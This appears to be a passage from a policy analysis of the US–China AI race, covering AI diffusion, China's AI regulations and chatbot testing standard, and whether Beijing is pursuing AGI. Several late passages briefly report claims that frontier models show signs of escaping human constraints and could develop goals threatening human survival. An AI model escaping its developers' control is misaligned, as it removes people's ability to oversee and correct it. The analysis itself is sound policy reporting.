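His evidence about robots has held up least well. In 2023 he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. China also has more than 100 million manufacturing workers, roughly eight times as many as the United States, so the two countries were adding robots at a similar rate per worker. By that measure, China was neither slow to adopt robots nor as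 far ahead as the totals suggest. Many of these machines repeat fixed motions and don't use AI, so the figures are better evidence that Chinese factories will buy new equipment than that they use AI.

AI adoption is supposed to raise productivity, but it is too early to tell from the data whether it has. China's growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. This slump came before generative AI, and Ding notes that productivity slowed in many other countries too. His theory also says that gains arrive decades after a new technology does. If neither China nor the United States shows a clear gain from AI in the next few years, that would be consistent with his theory, so the theory will be hard to test soon.

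### Can the state close the gap?

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread the use of AI in six areas, including industry, scientific research and public services. The targets are more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't define what counts as use, so a phone with an AI assistant could count toward the targets without changing how anyone works.

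Through a campaign like this, the government can supply some of what Ding says is missing. It can pay for computing capacity, tell state-owned companies to buy AI, and fund centers where firms try it out before committing. Computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, according to official figures. Ding recommends similar support for the United States, through applied technology centers and advisers who help small businesses.

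Skills are harder to produce by government order. China's education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018 and universities across the country soon offered it, but according to the Baidu paper, many couldn't give students enough practice. Ding's earlier testimony, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023), finds that the government has met its targets for research spending more reliably than its targets for education. In 2018, public spending on education was a smaller share of the economy in China than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa. One explanation he reports is that education takes longer to show results. AI Plus also calls for AI teaching at every level of schooling, but its first deadline is 2027, which gives officials a strong incentive to pursue results they can measure by then.

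Ding himself said in 2023 that it was too early to judge China's investments in AI education. Students who began the first AI degrees in 2018 or 2019 have been working for only three or four years.

### Factories and cheap models

Other analysts agree with Ding that deployment decides who gains from AI, but disagree with him about which country leads. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, with AI at work in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. These examples don't show what share of factories or hospitals use AI, which is the point in dispute.

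Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire develop this argument further in a paper on what they call China's "diffusion-forward" strategy. According to a summary from Harvard, the American approach uses AI mainly to speed up mental work in a service economy, while the Chinese approach uses it in production, where China already has enormous scale. If they're right, surveys about chatbots in offices don't measure China's main use of AI.

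China's large manufacturing sector is an advantage. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so if AI made factories 10% more productive in both countries, China's output would rise by 2.5% and America's by 1%. But about three-quarters of China's economy is outside manufacturing, and Ding blames Japan's stall largely on slow computerization in services.

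The other advantage people claim for China is its cheap open-weight models. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is reducing the profits of expensive American AI with models that are good enough for mass use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a contest partly between platforms, such as open-source AI, where several winners can coexist and success depends on how widely industries adopt the technology. Chinese models do seem to be spreading. According to Yicai Global's account of the September report, they took the top six places in a global ranking of AI usage. However, such rankings count only the traffic their compilers can see, so they may miss companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

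Open models are weak evidence of a Chinese advantage in diffusion, because American companies can download them as easily as Chinese ones can. If cheap models are what small businesses need, China's labs are speeding up adoption in the United States as well. On Ding's theory, the country with more engineers able to use these models would gain more from them, and he thinks that country is the United States.

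China would also gain influence over the countries that build on its technology. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Chen points out that DeepSeek has tuned its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. China could export the two together, particularly to poorer countries that care about price, and Chen asks what would then happen to American influence. People have good reason to worry about this, but the contest is over markets, and holding back safety rules at home would do little to win it. Chips may be the tighter limit for now, as Moonshot's halt on new subscribers suggests.

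### Ding's warning to the United States

Ding's prediction that America will come out ahead depends on America keeping its advantages, and he has become less sure that it will. In a January 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, partly reposted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he credited the Trump administration's AI plan with identifying slow adoption as the main bottleneck. But he compared the administration's efforts to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, and said it had done "much more damage" than good to the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

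Ding worries most about human capital, which the interview presents as the key to winning. He had already criticized policies that turn away Chinese students. In his 2023 testimony, he asked for support for community colleges that train AI workers and complained that Washington's usual answer for any important technology is more money for research. A country that followed his advice would spend on technicians in places like Iowa and on helping small firms use existing models.

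A safety law could still slow adoption if it made AI expensive or legally risky for those small firms. Rules that apply only to the developers of the most powerful models would mostly not affect them. The Stimson Center argues that public trust and safety will decide who succeeds, in which case some regulation would help AI spread. That's plausible for hospitals and banks, which can't easily use a system they don't trust, but China's 700 million users suggest that people will use chatbots before questions of trust and safety are settled.

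## What China's AI rules and aims show

The race claim assumes that Chinese developers don't face the kind of rules that would slow American ones. Schmidt said in 2021 that China "is not busy stopping things because of regulation", but Beijing began writing binding rules for AI that same year. In *Eric Schmidt on Confronting China*, an interview with the Washington think tank CEPA, he acknowledged "the recent crackdown on Chinese Big Tech", but all his complaints about AI rules were about Europe.

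Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, now counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years.

### What companies have to do

| Subject | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Register the algorithm within 10 working days of launch and let users turn recommendations off |
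| Synthetic media | In force January 2023 | Check users' identities, label deepfakes and "dispel rumors" spread with the product |
| Generative AI | In force August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before opening a chatbot to the public |
| Labeling | In force September 2025 | Put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file |
| Ethics review | AI-specific rules issued April 2026 | Have a committee review AI projects before they go ahead |
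| AI companions | In force July 2026 | Offer no virtual partners to minors and get parental consent for users under 14 |

The registration duty applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", which roughly means services that can influence what many people think or do. It covers a chatbot open to everyone, but not a model that checks welds in a factory.

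Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company that wants to launch a new chatbot in China must first sample its training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It must then write at least 2,000 test questions on subjects from subversion to age discrimination and put 1,000 of them to the model, which has to answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. To stop companies from passing by refusing everything, the standard also requires that the model refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

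The company sends its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials try the model themselves before the national office decides whether to register it.

The rules delayed some early applicants and deterred others. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after unveiling it, though the product's weaknesses may explain some of the wait. Sheehan reports that some companies waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. By the end of March 2025, however, the CAC had registered 346 services. It publishes the names of the services it approves but not of those it rejects, so outsiders can't calculate what share of applications fail.

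China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) let officials issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. In the first phase of a campaign in the spring of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and AI agents. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a wider shift from writing rules to active supervision.

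### How the 2023 draft changed

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that heavy rules could be "a real impediment" to Chinese firms. They were referring to an April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures, which the government changed substantially before July.

| | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Guarantee that it is true and accurate | Take "effective measures" to make it more so |
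| Output | Must be true and accurate | Take steps to improve accuracy and reliability |
| After a forbidden answer | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the problem promptly |
| Security assessment | Every service open to the public | Only services that can influence public opinion |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan | Left to other laws |

Companies can show that they took measures to make their training data accurate, even though they can't guarantee that billions of web pages are true. The final text also exempts research and any product that isn't open to the public in mainland China. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the draft's demand that all training data comply with censorship would have set Chinese companies back by months. They built their early models on foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia.

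In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding correctly predicted that officials would soften the training-data rules but keep the content duties for public chatbots. He also expected those duties to push companies toward business software rather than products for the public. He was mostly wrong about that, since chatbots later reached hundreds of millions of Chinese users.

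The rules on AI companions followed a similar course. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. Its rules on children, however, are stricter than the draft's. The newsletter comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization that belongs to one of the working groups that write China's standards.

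### Which dangers the rules cover

Most of the binding rules protect either consumers or the Party's control of information. The chatbot test mainly protects the Party's control, although its questions on discrimination also serve the public. The labeling and companion rules lean toward protecting consumers. The rules on recommendation algorithms do some of both. They also cover apps that assign work, after an investigation into the deadlines that algorithms set for delivery drivers caused an outcry.

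Almost none of China's binding AI rules deal with severe harm from advanced models, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. This is easy to miss in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese "AI safety" rule may be about stopping a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of the state's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

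The government addresses severe harm mostly through non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which bodies under the CAC revise each year. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, pointed out in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that the third edition, from September, lists loss of control as a risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents these revisions as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law.

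Standards are harder to classify. An industry ministry official said in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Most are voluntary on paper, but companies seeking approval have to meet any standard the regulator uses to judge applications, such as the chatbot test. The standards body's work on AI agents could become binding in the same way. Its 90-page report lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks.

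Company pledges are weaker still. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about the results. Two months later, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this effort. The government's research academy for telecommunications also runs safety assessments, which companies register for themselves, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in Ding's newsletter, ChinAI.

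Chinese developers' safety practices are uneven. Ding told Asterisk that about half of the Chinese models he had reviewed came with some discussion of ethics or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content. More recently, a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in hacking, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the autumn of 2026, the newsletter reported improvements. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department.

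Concordia's own monitoring is less encouraging about loss of control. In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that leading models were getting better safeguards against misuse but making no progress on loss of control. In August it reported that the project's risk scores had risen severalfold. The project also rates models from other countries, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models.

China may be preparing binding rules on dangerous AI abilities. In July 2026 officials discussed licenses and export limits for advanced models with Chinese companies, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report. By late October China had new AI export controls, though Concordia's analysts didn't think they would end open-weight releases. It isn't clear that safety is the motive. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping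 Headlines World AI Conference* wondered whether such limits come from concern about the models' behavior or from fear of losing Chinese know-how. Lawfare expects rules on hacking because it thinks someone will eventually use a Chinese open-weight model for a hack that embarrasses the Party.

### Whether the rules slowed China down

China's labs went from years behind to months behind while these rules were in force. This is only partial evidence against the 2023 forecast, because the strict draft that prompted the forecast never took effect and nobody knows what it would have done.

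Sheehan was writing just after Donald Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program for the government to test powerful models 30 days before release. Trump had canceled an earlier version, which asked for 90 days, because of America's lead over China, saying "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". Sheehan responds that China imposed far heavier requirements and largely caught up anyway. He doesn't think the rules helped. In his view, capital, talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and China trains more top AI researchers than any other country.

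China's record shows that regulation and rapid AI progress are compatible, but it doesn't establish whether the rules slowed that progress, because there is no comparable China without them. If the rules delayed the leading labs by two months, a gap that is now three months would otherwise have been one month.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind the closed models, so regulation delayed its release by at most 64 days. Either approval now takes weeks instead of months, or a company with a registered service can update it without waiting long. Sheehan's account supports the first explanation. Officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but years of meetings with companies and reviews of their tests have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

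The exemption for research probably matters more than officials' leniency, because a company waiting for approval can go on training its next model. If every release comes three months late, the company's delay stays at three months rather than growing with each release. It loses revenue and user feedback in the meantime, which hurts a small firm more than Alibaba. The measures also regulate services and don't mention publishing a model's weights. Some research does require ethics review. Since December 2023 China has required institutions that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up review committees, and in April 2026 it added rules specific to AI. But most of the committees are run by the institutions themselves, so a review needn't mean a long wait for the regulator.

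It also helped that the rules focus on content. A company can meet many of the content duties with filters that check the user's question and the model's answer, without affecting the model's ability to write code or solve equations. American companies also train their chatbots to refuse some requests, though no law requires it.

So an opponent of regulation could replace Schmidt's premise with a better one, that China regulates the content its models may produce, while an American safety law would regulate what models can do. The distinction is fair, and China's experience is weak evidence about a law that capped the size of models or halted training. It is much more relevant to a law requiring tests before release, since China requires such tests, with a longer wait than anything in Trump's order. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because Chinese labs were following an approach that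 others had already shown to work, and a delay could hurt a leader more than a follower.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Many versions of the race claim also assume that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. Toner is skeptical. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she called AGI a "messy and contested" concept and described a recent discussion whose Chinese organizers couldn't agree whether to focus on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or on AI development more broadly. Their disagreement suggests that China has no settled plan, though a few organizers can't speak for the leadership.

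William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, Toner's colleagues at CSET, think China is pursuing AGI and practical applications at the same time. If they're right, the official focus on factories and hospitals is weak evidence about whether Beijing also wants AGI. They also point to Chinese research on other routes to AGI, such as AI modeled on the brain, which comparisons of chatbots leave out.

The two sides can read the same document differently because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many kinds of task. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and either reading made sense. Even where the term does mean AGI, it may not mean what AGI means in Washington. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and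 Zeng, 2026), a conversation about superintelligence in the *People's Daily*, begins with the remark that people are full of enthusiasm when they talk about AGI.

Some Chinese companies appear to want AI that can improve itself. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

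That means part of the race claim could still be true, since a company could reach AGI without its government having planned it. But a government racing for AGI would presumably gather scarce chips for its best labs, and Moonshot, one of China's strongest labs, ran short of computing capacity. This is the best public evidence for Toner's view, though it doesn't rule out a secret program.

Official statements mostly emphasize applications. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said that deployment should lead technical innovation, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). He listed mining, work at heights and disaster relief among the priorities. He also promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law, which China doesn't yet have, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes.

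Wang's remarks at the same press conference, reported in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (Zhou, 2026), don't suggest a plan to slow the industry. Wang mentioned safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, but also lower compliance costs and "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment with more room for error. A promise to hurry is weak evidence in any case, because the State Council put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and none appeared. In April 2026 state media ran two articles against a single national law, one of which said conditions were "not ripe".

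On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally, under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models had earlier rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

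The translation is also a problem, since some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The passage takes up only a few lines of a long essay that gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to complaints about export controls. It appeared three days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, when China had a good reason to look like a responsible partner. A follow-up on Qiushi's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for AI to stay under human control but also for industry to have reasonable room to experiment.

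The essay shows that a Party writer can now discuss human extinction in the Party's own journal, which makes it hard to argue that Beijing is unaware of the danger. It doesn't show that the government will slow down, and Qing didn't call for a slowdown. Someone who believes an intelligence explosion is near has reason both to fear it and to try to get there first. A binding requirement to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities would be much better evidence of Beijing's intentions, if the government enforced it against a company like Z.ai even when that hurt the company's business.
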